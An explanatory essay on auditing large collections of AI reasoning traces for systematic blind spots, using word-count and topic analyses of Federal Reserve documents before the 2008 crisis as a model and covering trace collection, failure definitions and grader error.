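# Reading AI reasoning traces in bulk to find systematic blind spots

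## What this kind of audit is and what it takes from the study of central banks

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a large language model may produce pages of it before forecasting an election or approving a contract. People usually read these texts one at a time to find out why a particular answer went wrong. A bulk audit analyzes thousands of them together. It measures which topics the texts cover at length and which they omit, then tests whether the omissions are associated with wrong answers. Much of the method comes from economics, where researchers have long counted words in central bank documents.

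Auditors read traces in bulk because some mistakes are hard to see in a single text. A reader can check a sum or a claim that is on the page, but if the model never raised a risk and the reader did not think of it either, the argument will seem complete. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how hard omissions are to notice. They gave each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had planted a contradiction, 69% of readers said yes, compared with 39% when they had cut out a necessary premise or step. About 16% also reported an error in explanations that had none, so the true detection rate for omissions is below 39%. AI models given the same task showed the same weakness. Omissions were also the most common fault the team found in the ordinary output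 of six models.

These readers answered one quick question about a picture. An expert with time and a checklist would do better, but would still learn only that one text lacks one thing, and that omission may be due to chance or good judgement. If the same thing is missing from nearly every text where it belongs, chance is no longer a good explanation.

### The basic terms

Suppose a city's planning office gives a model the file on each of its building projects and asks whether the project will finish on time. The model works through the problem in writing, then gives an answer and a level of confidence. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, is called a *reasoning trace*. One trace might cover the contractor's record, the budget and the winter weather. A *corpus* is a collection of texts that someone analyses together, such as all the traces the model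 wrote for the planning office.

A *consideration* is a fact, risk or possibility that bears on the right answer, such as the chance that a permit arrives late. A *failure* is an outcome that counts as wrong under a standard the auditors fixed before reading the traces. For example, the model answers "on time", but the building opens months after the contract date. The auditors fix the standard first because someone who has already read the traces can, without meaning to, adjust it to fit a pattern they noticed.

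A *blind spot* is a consideration that a model regularly neglects where it matters, causing more failures. For example, late permits are a blind spot if the model rarely mentions them on projects that still need a permit, and therefore predicts that too many of those projects will be on time. Failing to mention permits isn't enough to establish a blind spot, because the file may show that the project already has its permit, or the model may allow for the delay without writing it down.

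Two measures describe a text as a whole. *Tone* measures how positive, negative or doubtful a text sounds. A 200-word trace with six reassuring words and two worried ones has a net positive tone of four words, or 20 per thousand. *Topic share* is the fraction of a text about one subject. If 60 of the 200 words are about the weather, its share is 30%.

### Forecasts that come with a story

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, sets interest rates through the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The seven members of the Federal Reserve's board and the presidents of its twelve regional banks take part in the discussion. The minutes of each meeting appear three weeks after the decision and summarise the debate, though, according to the website Federal Reserve History, they do not identify participants. The transcripts, which give the speakers' own words with light editing,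 appear after about five years.

The committee also receives a forecast from the Federal Reserve's staff. From 1964 this came in a document called the Greenbook, after its cover, until the Tealbook replaced it in June 2010. The committee received the Greenbook about six days before each meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. It contained point forecasts, which are single numbers for quantities such as growth and unemployment, and a narrative that explained them. *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts* (Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah, 2022) reports that the staff developed the two together over about two weeks, usually finishing the narrative within a day or two of finishing the numbers.

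These documents are unusually convenient for a researcher because each contains a numerical forecast and a narrative, and official statistics show the forecast's error some months later. Suppose the staff forecast growth of 2.5% in a text full of words like "sluggish" and "adverse", and growth comes in at 1.5%. One such case means nothing, but over hundreds of documents a researcher can check whether gloomy narratives tend to precede outcomes that are worse than forecast. If they do, the staff's words contained information that their numbers left out, and they could have made better forecasts. Sharpe and colleagues found such a pattern for growth and unemployment up to four quarters ahead.

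The words can hold more information than the number because a point forecast gives only one value, while a narrative can describe the range of plausible outcomes and the direction in which things might go wrong. Forecasters also rarely predict a fall in output before a recession has begun, and a forecaster who is reluctant to predict one may still express worry in the text.

A word list applies the same standard to every document, which no reader could do across forty years of Greenbooks. The part that Sharpe and colleagues analysed grew from about 2,000 words to about 9,000, and its authors changed from one round to the next. The method is crude because it takes little account of context, but anyone can repeat it. It also shows when a word is missing. A substantial fraction of the Greenbooks never used "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and mentions stayed rare even in the run-up to the 2008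 financial crisis.

Economists have applied the approach to the committee's own discussions. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) used nearly forty years of transcripts and staff documents to test whether the policymakers' words add information to the staff forecast.

An AI system that reasons, answers and later turns out right or wrong produces the same three things.

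| Central bank | AI system | Invented building example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast narrative | Reasoning trace | Working on the contractor, the budget and the weather |
| Point forecast | Answer with stated confidence | "On time", 80% confident |
| Forecast error, once the statistics appear | Graded failure | The building opens late |

The last row is a looser match than the others because a forecast error has a size and a direction, while a failure is often just a yes or a no. The model's stated confidence partly makes up for this, since a wrong answer given with 95% confidence is a larger error than one given with 55% confidence.

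One weakness of the first row is that a trace may not have produced the answer that follows it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting and found that in 434 of 697 incorrect traces, the visible reasoning gave no way to derive the answer.

### Where the correspondence breaks

Researchers who study central banks have few documents and only one history to work with. The sample that Sharpe and colleagues used runs from 1970 to 2009, with a Greenbook nearly every month until 1981 and eight a year after that, for a total of roughly 360 texts covering a handful of recessions. The committee cannot repeat its deliberations from the autumn of 2007, but a model can work through the same case as many times as the budget allows. For *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), researchers generated 100 traces on each of 60 competition mathematics problems, 6,000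 in all. With data like that, an auditor can compare successful and failed attempts at the *same* problem, so a difference between them cannot come from one problem being harder than another.

Reruns show more precisely what a model tends to write about a case, but they should not each count as new evidence, because the case still has only one outcome. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models on the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Despite the many forecasts, there were only 104 matches to score them against, and none of the 21 pairwise differences between the models was statistically significant. The models' probabilities for the same match were also highly correlated, at 0.943 on average.

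Before the tournament, the same seven models predicted the winner of each group under four conditions. All 28 forecasts for Group K picked Portugal, but Colombia won. Every model may have neglected the same consideration, or Portugal may have been a sensible favourite that lost. Another thousand forecasts of Group K would not show which explanation is right, but forecasts of a few dozen other groups in which the same consideration mattered might. Likewise, in the building example, the number of projects limits what an auditor can learn about failure, however many traces the model writes on each.

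The other large difference is who writes the text, and for whom. FOMC members know that the public will eventually read what they say. The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* explains that the five-year delay is meant to help them speak candidly. A student of central banks therefore has to ask whether a topic is absent because nobody thought of it or because nobody wanted it on the record.

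A trace has no such audience in the ordinary sense, but developers reward a model for some outputs over others during training, and this shapes how it writes. If training favoured short traces, a topic may be missing only because the model was being brief. If training favoured a show of care, words like "however" and "perhaps" may be habits that indicate little doubt. The absolute count of any word is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing counts from the same model, across cases or across attempts at one case, is safer because the model's habits are present on both sides of the comparison.

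A committee is also protected by its members' different careers, since only one of nineteen people needs to think of a risk and raise it. A thousand runs of one model lack this protection because they all share the same training, though chance variation will sometimes bring up a neglected consideration. This is a reason to expect blind spots in AI traces to be more uniform than those of a committee, and so easier to detect by counting.

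### How mature the method is

The parts of this kind of audit exist, and researchers have tested many of them separately. For human reasoning, work on the Greenbook links its text to later forecast errors. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this on a larger scale, comparing patterns in 55,463 rationales from human forecasters with the accuracy of their forecasts.

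In AI research, studies that link traces to correctness mostly concern how a model reasons. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used labelled reasoning steps in 500 traces to predict which answers were right, and found that checking and renewed analysis after exploration were associated with correct answers. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which compared right and wrong traces within each of three models, gives reason for caution. In all three, the wrong traces had a higher density of backtracking and slightly fewer sentences, but the other surface differences varied by model. Neither study concerns which facts about the world a model failed to consider.

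Schröder and colleagues sorted 1,456 of the rationales that models gave for football forecasts by the evidence they mentioned, such as injuries, betting odds or recent form. Models with web access mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often than models without it. The team did not test whether forecasts were worse when their rationales left out a type of evidence, such as injuries. The rationales were also short justifications, written under an instruction not to reveal hidden reasoning, so they are not reasoning traces in the strict sense.

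*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has an aim closer to that of this kind of audit. Its software combines many traces into a profile of a model, with the stated aim of revealing the model's blind spots. But the benchmark built to test it consists of 130 single traces into which another model had inserted errors, and none of the paper's five categories of error (overthinking, safety, knowledge, logic and form) covers a consideration that the model never raised.

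A study of inflation forecasts comes closest to a full transfer of the economists' methods. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT forecast American inflation for 2021 from the data available at four dates. The prompt cast the model as either a senior economist who remembered the 1970s or a junior one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Stevanović then applied economists' word lists to 79 of the written justifications. The "senior" texts mentioned the 1970s two to three times as often as the "junior" ones, and their tone shifted from mild reassurance in January to alarm about inflation by July, while the "junior" texts stayed reassuring throughout. The January forecasts averaged 3.87% for the senior role and 2.42% for the junior, while actual inflation averaged 6.93%.

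Texts that discussed the 1970s at length came with smaller forecast errors, which is the kind of relation an audit is meant to find. But Stevanović presents the word counts only as description and does not test them against the errors. The design could hardly support such a test, because the prompt put the 1970s into the senior role and there was only one year of inflation to forecast.

No published study appears to run the whole chain, from the economists' text measures through a corpus of AI reasoning traces to a test of whether neglected considerations lead to failures. Anyone who attempts it now is joining parts that different people built for different texts, and should expect to recheck each one on traces before relying on it. The work falls into these steps:

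1. Collect the traces, and fix what counts as failure before reading them.
2. Check how far the traces reveal what produced the answers.
3. Measure tone, topic shares and the kinds of reasoning step.
4. Compare the considerations the model raises with those a competent reasoner would raise.
5. Test whether failures are more common where the model neglects a consideration.
6. Add the neglected consideration to the prompt, count the change in failures, and act on the result.

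## How text analysis showed what the Federal Reserve overlooked before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis began in the American housing market. Lenders had made a growing number of *subprime* mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, and banks had packaged them into securities for investors. Two further instruments made the risk harder to follow. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) bundles slices of such securities into a new one, and a *credit default swap* (CDS) works like insurance on a debt. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread through these securities and swaps to banks and insurers far from the housing market.

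The Federal Reserve was responsible for monitoring the stability of the financial system and had about 500 economists and 2,500 supervisory staff. Researchers have searched the transcripts of its policy committee from the years when the danger grew to find what members discussed and what they left out. This is probably the clearest case of a human blind spot found in a body of text, though one crisis is not enough to prove that the neglect caused the failure.

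### What the word counts showed

In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) counted key terms in the transcripts of all FOMC meetings from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and terms related to growth almost as often. Members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages, CDOs or CDSs until 2007, when the counts jumped.

Mentions of CDOs in the meetings stayed rare even though worldwide issuance roughly doubled in 2004 and nearly doubled again in each of the next two years. This is stronger evidence that the committee overlooked CDOs than the contrast with inflation, because the committee meets to set an interest rate and would talk mostly about inflation and growth in any year.

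The counts also don't measure how worried the committee was. In an account of their work on the economics website VoxEU, the same researchers extended the CDO and CDS counts to 2008 and found that they fell that year, despite the crisis. They attributed this to the committee's shift from diagnosing the trouble to containing it.

The committee had also seen similar problems in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The fund had borrowed heavily to trade complex derivatives, relying on models that extrapolated from recent prices. The Federal Reserve brokered its rescue, and one governor, Laurence Meyer, told the committee at a meeting that it should study the episode. After that meeting and one conference call, members mentioned the fund only twice before 2007, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues also searched the Federal Reserve's wider output of research,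 speeches and testimony from 1998 to 2008 and found that 12 of 14,253 documents mentioned the fund.

### The meeting that did discuss housing

By June 2005 the press was worrying about a housing bubble, and the committee held a long discussion that opened with five staff reports. One staff economist warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. Another thought the risks were overstated, because mortgage insurers held a large cushion against losses and rising house prices had increased owners' equity, though that equity depended on the prices that were in doubt.

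Several committee members had sharper worries. The president of the Atlanta bank called price rises in parts of Florida unsustainable and said his supervision staff saw "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies pointed out that adjustable-rate loans had gone from 16% to 50% of new mortgages in a year. She added that lenders were moving unconventional loans off their books and into private securities, which made it hard for supervisors to object. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether the buyers of those securities would be the last to recognise the risk in them.

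The discussion changed little. Other members called the presentations comforting and reassuring, and the committee raised its benchmark rate by a quarter point, continuing on a predictable path, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Greenspan Put, aka “Be Nice to Banks”, Trumped Recognition of Housing Bubble* (2011). The members also considered tighter supervision at some length but largely dismissed it. By the end of the second day, Bies was "not overly concerned" because banks had record profits and capital. But she had argued earlier that risk was moving out of the banks, so their capital was at best partial protection.

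In September, she brought up the market for mortgage securities again. When she finished, Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed a coffee break, and her questions seem to have gone unanswered.

### Subjects that stayed apart

Another weakness was that the committee's members seem to have discussed each of the issues behind the crisis separately. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2014) used a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together, on transcripts from 2000 to 2008. Members talked about house prices, subprime lending and financial instruments, but did not join them into one account in which falling prices led to defaults, defaults to losses on securities, and those losses to trouble for the whole economy. A later version of the paper, *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), traces this weakness to the way members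 made sense of the economy.

A topic model sorts by vocabulary, so it can put two subjects in separate topics even if speakers often relate them. Separate topics alone are therefore weak evidence that speakers didn't connect the subjects. A more direct measure would be how often one speaker raises both subjects in the same turn and says that one affects the other. Without that measure, the conclusion depends largely on the team's close reading, which also supported it.

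At the December 2006 meeting, for example, several members described a two-track economy, with housing and car-making sluggish and everything else doing well. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan as chairman, noted that the weak part was about 15% of the economy. His arithmetic left out the securities through which losses on houses could reach the other 85%. The staff's main economic model had the same gap, since it assumed that house prices affected the economy mainly by changing consumers' wealth. Even on 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the committee said publicly that it was significantly concerned about inflation as well as growth.

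### Three forms of neglect

The transcripts contain three forms of neglect, and a word count can detect only the first.

| Form | Federal Reserve | Invented building example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | The hedge fund rescue of 1998 almost disappears from later meetings | The trace leaves out the missing permit | Count words |
| Mentioned but dismissed | Members raise the risks of new mortgages in June 2005, then take comfort in bank capital | The trace notes the missing permit but assumes, without checking, that it will arrive in time | Read the reason for setting it aside |
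| Mentioned but not connected | Members discuss housing in December 2006 as a small, separate part of the economy | The trace lists the permit as missing, then works out a schedule that ignores it | Check whether it affects the conclusion |

Counting mentions would give the June 2005 meeting the top score for covering housing. It would also give the top score to a trace that mentioned the permit without using it in the reasoning that followed.

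Dismissing a risk is often correct. A competent reasoner raises many risks and sets most of them aside, so an auditor who counted every dismissal as an error would be asking reasoners to treat every risk as serious. Dismissal becomes neglect when the reason given does not address the risk. Judging that requires understanding the argument, so this form takes longer to measure than the first and leaves more room for disagreement.

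### How attention changed after the crisis

Academic economists showed a similar pattern. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022), in *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, analysed 14,270 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of leading American economists, issued between 1999 and 2016. They counted a paper as about crises if its first five paragraphs contained the word "crisis" or "crises". The share of such papers averaged 8.3% before 2008 and 13.5% from 2008 on, peaking at 17.8% in 2011. It tended to lag measures of financial stress by about two years.

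Much of the earlier work behind the 8.3% average concerned crises in emerging economies, such as sudden reversals in the flow of foreign capital. When Levy and colleagues sorted the papers' abstracts into 500 topics, nine concerned crises, and the one about securitisation emerged only as a result of the 2008 crisis. The programme that had studied crises most before 2008 almost ignored that new topic. According to the team's column on VoxEU, economists in corporate finance and asset pricing took it up instead, and the number of crisis papers more than tripled in corporate finance and more than quadrupled in asset pricing. A corpus can therefore contain the right word without discussing the relevant danger. Searching for the word can also miss relevant papers, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge, because an author can discuss a crisis under another name.

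The Federal Reserve's increased attention to financial risks lasted after the crisis. In *The Financial Instability*, Kanelis, Kranzmann and Siklos (2025) sorted the paragraphs of its policy committee's minutes from 1993 to 2022 into 21 topics. The combined share of the minutes on three of these topics, financial conditions, risks to financial stability and the housing market, reached a low point between the dot-com crash of the early 2000s and the housing crisis. During the housing crisis it overtook the share on the committee's official goals of stable prices and full employment, and it has stayed around 20% since 2011.

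This rise shows that the minutes could have given more space to the subject. But the crisis caused much of the rise, so it is poor evidence of what the members should have discussed in 2005. Kanelis and colleagues cite work by Peek and others, who found that talk of financial instability in the transcripts before the crisis had a significant influence on interest rates. The committee therefore probably neglected how mortgage problems could spread through securities to the banks, rather than financial stability in general.

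### The hindsight objection

Golub and colleagues chose their search terms knowing what had gone wrong, and from the wide range they tried, they reported those they considered most important. Any committee leaves most of what could go wrong undiscussed, so a search that starts from a known disaster will often find that the committee said little about it. In 2005, a list of dangers to the American economy might have included a collapse of the dollar, an oil shock or a flu pandemic, and the transcripts might have shown low counts for some of these as well. If one of them had happened instead, researchers could now be presenting that low count as the blind spot.

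This weakens the evidence from the counts considerably, but it does not refute the argument, because people had warned of the danger beforehand. Golub and colleagues cite warnings in 2003 from the investor Warren Buffett and from Claudio Borio and William White, who spoke at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium. At the 2005 symposium, Raghuram Rajan argued that pay schemes and financial innovation encouraged investors to follow the herd and chase short-term profits at the risk of catastrophe. Inside the Federal Reserve, the economist Michael Gibson had written in 2004 that CDOs were vulnerable to clustered defaults and to a downturn in the business cycle.

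Even this reply relies partly on hindsight. People remember Rajan's speech because he turned out to be right, and have forgotten speeches about dangers that never arrived. The warnings show that the committee could have considered the subject, but not that it deserved priority over everything else people were warning about.

In *Fed Abandoned Its Duty in Pre-Crisis Housing Bubble Posture*, Alford (2010) disputes a defence of the Federal Reserve which held that economists had not agreed that there was a bubble and that theory offered no reliable way to identify one. Alford calls the lack of consensus irrelevant. This seems right as a judgement on the committee's reasoning, since its members could have asked what would happen if prices fell without knowing whether they would. In one June 2005 presentation, staff did use simulations to answer worries about a bubble, but they ran them on the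 model that left out effects through the financial system.

### What an analyst could have done in 2005

Because of the five-year delay, an outsider in 2005 could read transcripts only up to about 2000. For later meetings, they would have had to rely on the minutes, where a remark like Bies's might be shortened to a clause. Someone inside the Federal Reserve could have worked from the discussions themselves.

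Either analyst could have listed the warnings that economists, investors and journalists had published by then, including those that now look foolish, and finalized the list before reading the committee's texts. The analyst could then have compared how often the committee mentioned each subject with measurable changes, such as the doubling of CDO issuance and the jump in adjustable-rate mortgages, both visible in market data. Where a market was growing fast but mentions of it were not, the analyst could have read every passage about it to see how the committee handled the subject after someone raised it.

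The analysis would have produced a list of neglected subjects that included credit derivatives, with no sure way to tell which subjects would matter. Such a list is far from a forecast, but it would have justified asking the staff a question, such as who would bear the losses on mortgage securities if house prices fell by 20%, the staff's own upper estimate of how overvalued houses were. Asking it would have taken a few weeks of someone's time.

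### Why the counts cannot explain the neglect

Golub and colleagues considered four explanations for the committee's lack of concern. The first is capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they regulate. The researchers found no sign of corruption, but public documents would be unlikely to show it. A subtler version, in which officials absorb the industry's outlook without noticing, is more plausible but very hard to prove.

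The researchers think Greenspan's faith in free markets is too simple an explanation for what the Federal Reserve overlooked, since he warned in a 2005 speech that derivatives could spread losses if a leading dealer failed. They describe a broader set of shared assumptions: the central bank should concentrate on inflation, investors' self-interest would mostly keep risk in check, and the bank could limit the damage after a bubble burst. The aftermath of the dot-com crash had seemed to confirm the last assumption.

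Economic models may have been the problem, although their influence is hard to see in the committee's words. The committee rarely cited academic theories, and the efficient markets hypothesis, which many critics blame for the crisis, never appears in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007. But the models influenced the committee indirectly through the staff's Greenbook. In the transcripts from 2005 to 2007, over 60% of references to the Greenbook were supportive. The first part of the January 2006 edition, which contained the summary and forecast, gave 3 of its 51 pages to financial matters. In September 2007 the research director admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets did not feed directly into the staff's models.

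In explaining what the Federal Reserve overlooked, Golub and colleagues put the most emphasis on the routine of its committee meetings. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so one person's worry seldom led to an exchange. The meetings also aimed at consensus on a single interest rate. Senior staff from the division that supervised banks attended only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007.

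Each of these explanations predicts few mentions of CDOs, so counting mentions cannot distinguish between them. Golub and colleagues had to use other evidence, such as attendance, memoirs and the order in which people spoke. The two teams also differ in emphasis, and Fligstein and colleagues treat macroeconomic theory as central. The working papers give that view some support, because academic economists also paid little attention to securitisation before 2008, even though they had no five-minute turns and no rate to agree on. But shared theory and bad routines can reinforce each other, and neither team could compare the committee with another that had the same theory but different routines.

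The right remedy depends on the cause. Longer discussions might help a committee that cuts its dissenters short, but would do little for one whose members all rely on a model without a financial sector. Similarly, if an auditor finds that an AI model rarely mentions permits, the model may not know that permits cause delays, it may know but fail to think of them, or training may have taught it to leave minor points out of its writing. The count would be low in all three cases, so the auditor could not tell from it which remedy to try.

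## Collecting the reasoning traces and defining failure

The researchers who studied the Federal Reserve could use only the transcripts that already existed, but an auditor of an AI model can generate the texts they need. This helps only if the auditor makes the main choices before anyone sees the results, because most of them are hard to change fairly afterward.

### Full traces and summaries

An audit should use the exact model version that people rely on, since a new version may behave differently. Published studies can be unclear about which model they tested. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on predicting the output of computer programs. It calls one of them o4-mini when describing the method and GPT-4o when giving results. Those are different models, so a reader can't be sure which one made the errors.

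Outsiders cannot get the full trace for most leading models. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2, and supplies a summary only on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. A different model writes a summary of it, which the newer Claude models omit by default. Google's summaries for Gemini are also optional and can be empty, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of its developer documentation.

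Access to full reasoning used to be wider. AWS's *Extended thinking* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while customers had to ask their account team for full reasoning from the Claude 4 models. The main exception to restricted access now is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

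A summary of the reasoning is a poor basis for studying omissions. If it doesn't mention permits, the model may have ignored them, or the summarising model may have left them out as a minor detail. Anthropic and OpenAI report how many tokens (word fragments) the raw reasoning used, so an auditor can see how much the summary compresses. When 20,000 tokens of reasoning become a 300-word summary, a missing topic is very weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

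Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer does not solve the problem. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places under fixed rules. With its internal reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol could still write long derivations in its answers, but its accuracy was 25.7%, about the same as guessing, compared with 54.3% at medium reasoning effort. The written derivations evidently did not replace the hidden reasoning. Several current Claude models may also refuse to write their reasoning into the answer.

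An auditor who needs full traces may have to study an open-weight model, and the findings may not apply to closed models.

### Choosing cases and repeating them

The cases should resemble the model's real work, and someone must be able to establish the right answer. They should also be hard enough to produce failures. The models Abdollahi and colleagues tested were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input, so 20,496 runs produced only about 1,700 failures. Finished cases are convenient because the outcome is known, but the model may have seen that outcome in its training data. Cases that ended after the training data was collected are safer, if the file given to the model contains only what people knew at the time of the forecast.

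In the invented example, the planning office runs an open-weight model on its own computers and can read every trace in full. It selects 2,000 finished building projects, gives the model each file as it stood when work began, and asks five separate times whether the project will finish on time. This produces 10,000 traces, of which 3,000 give the wrong answer. In 500 of the projects, a permit was still pending.

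| Invented example | Projects | Traces | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit pending | 500 | 2,500 | 1,050 | 42% |
| No permit pending | 1,500 | 7,500 | 1,950 | 26% |
| All | 2,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

The gap of 16 percentage points is not yet evidence of a blind spot. Projects with a pending permit may be harder to predict, and the table doesn't show whether the model ever fails to discuss the permit.

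With only one trace per project, the office could not tell whether the model always gets a project wrong or got it wrong by chance. Chance can matter a good deal. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a small model's failed attempts at competition mathematics and had the model continue several times from the last valid step before an error. For more than 20% of the failed attempts, at least one new continuation reached the right answer.

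Collecting several traces per project also lets the auditor compare failed attempts with successful ones (a *within-problem comparison*). This works only on projects with both failures and successes. If every trace had an independent 30% chance of failing, 63% of projects would have both with three traces each, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Real failures cluster on hard projects, so the true shares would be lower. Each extra trace adds less than the one before, so an auditor with money left after five per project is usually better off adding projects. The later statistical test also has to account for having several traces from the same project.

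### What to record and how to protect users

The auditor should store each trace with the answer, the stated confidence, the full prompt, the model version, the date and any tools the model could use. A model with web search, for example, might find a permit that the file never mentions. The auditor should also record the settings, because a trace written at low effort may leave out permits only for brevity. Koussios and colleagues set output limits of between 8,192 and 128,000 tokens, depending on the model, and counted truncated responses separately. A truncated trace may lack a consideration that the model would have reached.

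Some cases will have no trace. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, current Claude models decide for each request whether to reason first, and no effort level guarantees that they will. A reply on OpenAI's behalf in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that summaries for the older o3 model can be missing, particularly when the request includes tools.

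Missing traces can result from the blind spot being studied. For example, a model may mistake a project with a pending permit for an easy one and answer at once, without writing any reasoning. An auditor who drops these cases loses the clearest examples of neglect and will underestimate the problem, so it is better to keep them as a separate group and report their failure rate.

In traces from real use, a model often repeats what users tell it and may add guesses, such as an illness inferred from a question about medicine, so removing names from the prompt is not enough to protect their privacy. Before anyone reads the texts, the auditor should check that the users' agreement permits the analysis, then replace identifying details in both prompt and trace with codes. Each person or firm should keep the same code throughout, so that a reader can recognise "Contractor 17" across projects. Sending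 the texts to another company's model for labelling also discloses them to that company.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Four kinds of failure cover most audits, and each needs its own standard.

| Kind of failure | What to fix in advance | Invented building example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Where the right answer comes from | The model answers "on time", but the building opens late |
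| Large forecast error | The measure of error and the cut-off | The model is 90% confident in the wrong answer |
| Harmful omission | What the answer must contain | The answer leaves out a safety inspection required by law |
| Broken rule | The wording of the rule | The model relies on a confidential bid that its instructions put off limits |

The invented audit uses the first kind, but its result can still depend on how it defines "late". Suppose the city extends a contract's deadline whenever a permit arrives late. If the auditor counts a building as late only when it misses the extended deadline, most permit delays disappear from the data, and neglecting them will look harmless. The office therefore uses the original deadline.

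Harmful omission is the riskiest kind of failure to use in a study of blind spots. If failing to mention permits counts as a failure, for example, then traces that don't mention permits will fail more often by definition. The omission that defines failure has to differ from the omission being tested, and the grader should look for it in the final answer, because that is what the user receives.

Auditors should also separate problems with a response's form from errors in judgement. Koussios and colleagues counted a response as wrong if their software could not find an answer in it, which is reasonable for scoring, but excluded such responses when they studied reasoning errors.

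### Graders and their mistakes

A grader is the person or program that applies the standard. The most reliable graders check answers against a fact. Abdollahi and colleagues ran each program to get its true output, and Koussios and colleagues used an exact solver. Such a grader can still extract the wrong answer from a model's response. Koussios and colleagues' software looked for a marker before the final answer and, if there was none, took the last number or true/false value in the text. If a response without the marker ended with a remark about some other number, the software would grade that number.

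Identifying omissions and broken rules usually requires a human or AI grader, who will make more mistakes. Experts should recheck a random sample, including some cases that the grader passed, to estimate how often it wrongly passes a case and how often it wrongly fails one. Random mistakes make real differences look smaller. If a grader in the invented example flipped 5% of all labels at random, the failure rates of 42% and 26% would become 42.8% and 28.4%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to 14.4.

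Labeling mistakes that depend on the trace are worse because they can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose traces fail 30% of the time whether or not they mention permits, but a grader who reads them is impressed by mentions of permits and excuses a tenth of the failures in those traces. The measured failure rates would be 27% with permits and 30% without, and the auditor would report a blind spot that does not exist. Whoever sets the failure label should therefore not have seen the trace. The same applies to an AI grader, so one prompt should not ask it both whether the answer failed and what the trace left out.

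### What is lost by reading only failures

Abdollahi and colleagues' failure labels met this standard because they came from running the code. Three researchers independently read each failed trace, marked where it first went wrong and described why, and three others reviewed their labels. The team sorted the failures into nine types. Computation errors, such as bad arithmetic, made up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. Skipping necessary steps, the type closest to neglect, was much rarer.

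Koussios and colleagues had too many failed responses to read them all, so they took up to three for each combination of model configuration, difficulty, task and answer type. If there were more than three, they chose the shortest, the median and the longest. This gave 2,960 failures from 36 model configurations. An AI agent diagnosed each one separately, looking for the earliest concrete error. Another agent then proposed categories without knowing which model or task the cases came from. A person merged these categories into five, and a new agent reclassified every case from scratch.

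That procedure keeps the most failure-prone models from dominating the sample and makes it harder for readers to find only what they expect. But a combination with 3 failures counts as much as one with 300, so the sample does not show how common each error is overall. The agents also cannot have read the raw reasoning of the Claude and GPT models in the study, because the developers do not release it. For those models, the agents could identify only the earliest visible error.

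Both teams read only failed traces, so they could describe what failures look like but not identify which features distinguish them from successes. Models may skip steps just as often when they get the answer right. Readers who know an answer is wrong will also search its trace until they find a fault, and might find similar faults in successful traces if they looked as hard.

In the invented example, 35% of the 3,000 failures concerned a project with a pending permit. To judge whether that is a lot, a reader also needs the 7,000 successes, which bring the share across all traces down to 25%. Abdollahi and colleagues compared the code complexity of failed and successful tasks, but not the traces, and unexpectedly found that the programs the models failed on had simpler branching on average.

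### Cutting up the traces and holding projects back

The auditor has to divide each trace into units to say where something happens or how much space it gets. Sentences are easy to find and short enough to label, but they can separate related ideas, as when one sentence notes a missing permit and the next assumes it will arrive in time. Longer steps keep such ideas together, but their boundaries are harder to define. Zhu and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which is easy to repeat but depends on how a model lays out its text. Numbering the sentences and keeping the paragraph breaks is safest, because later measurements can then use either unit.

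Zhu and colleagues had an AI model judge each segment, with human checks, and found that over 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. But the failed traces were much longer than the successful ones, mostly because the reasoning model kept writing after the error. The extra text makes the error appear earlier when its position is measured as a share of the trace, so the figure does not show that errors happen within the first few sentences.

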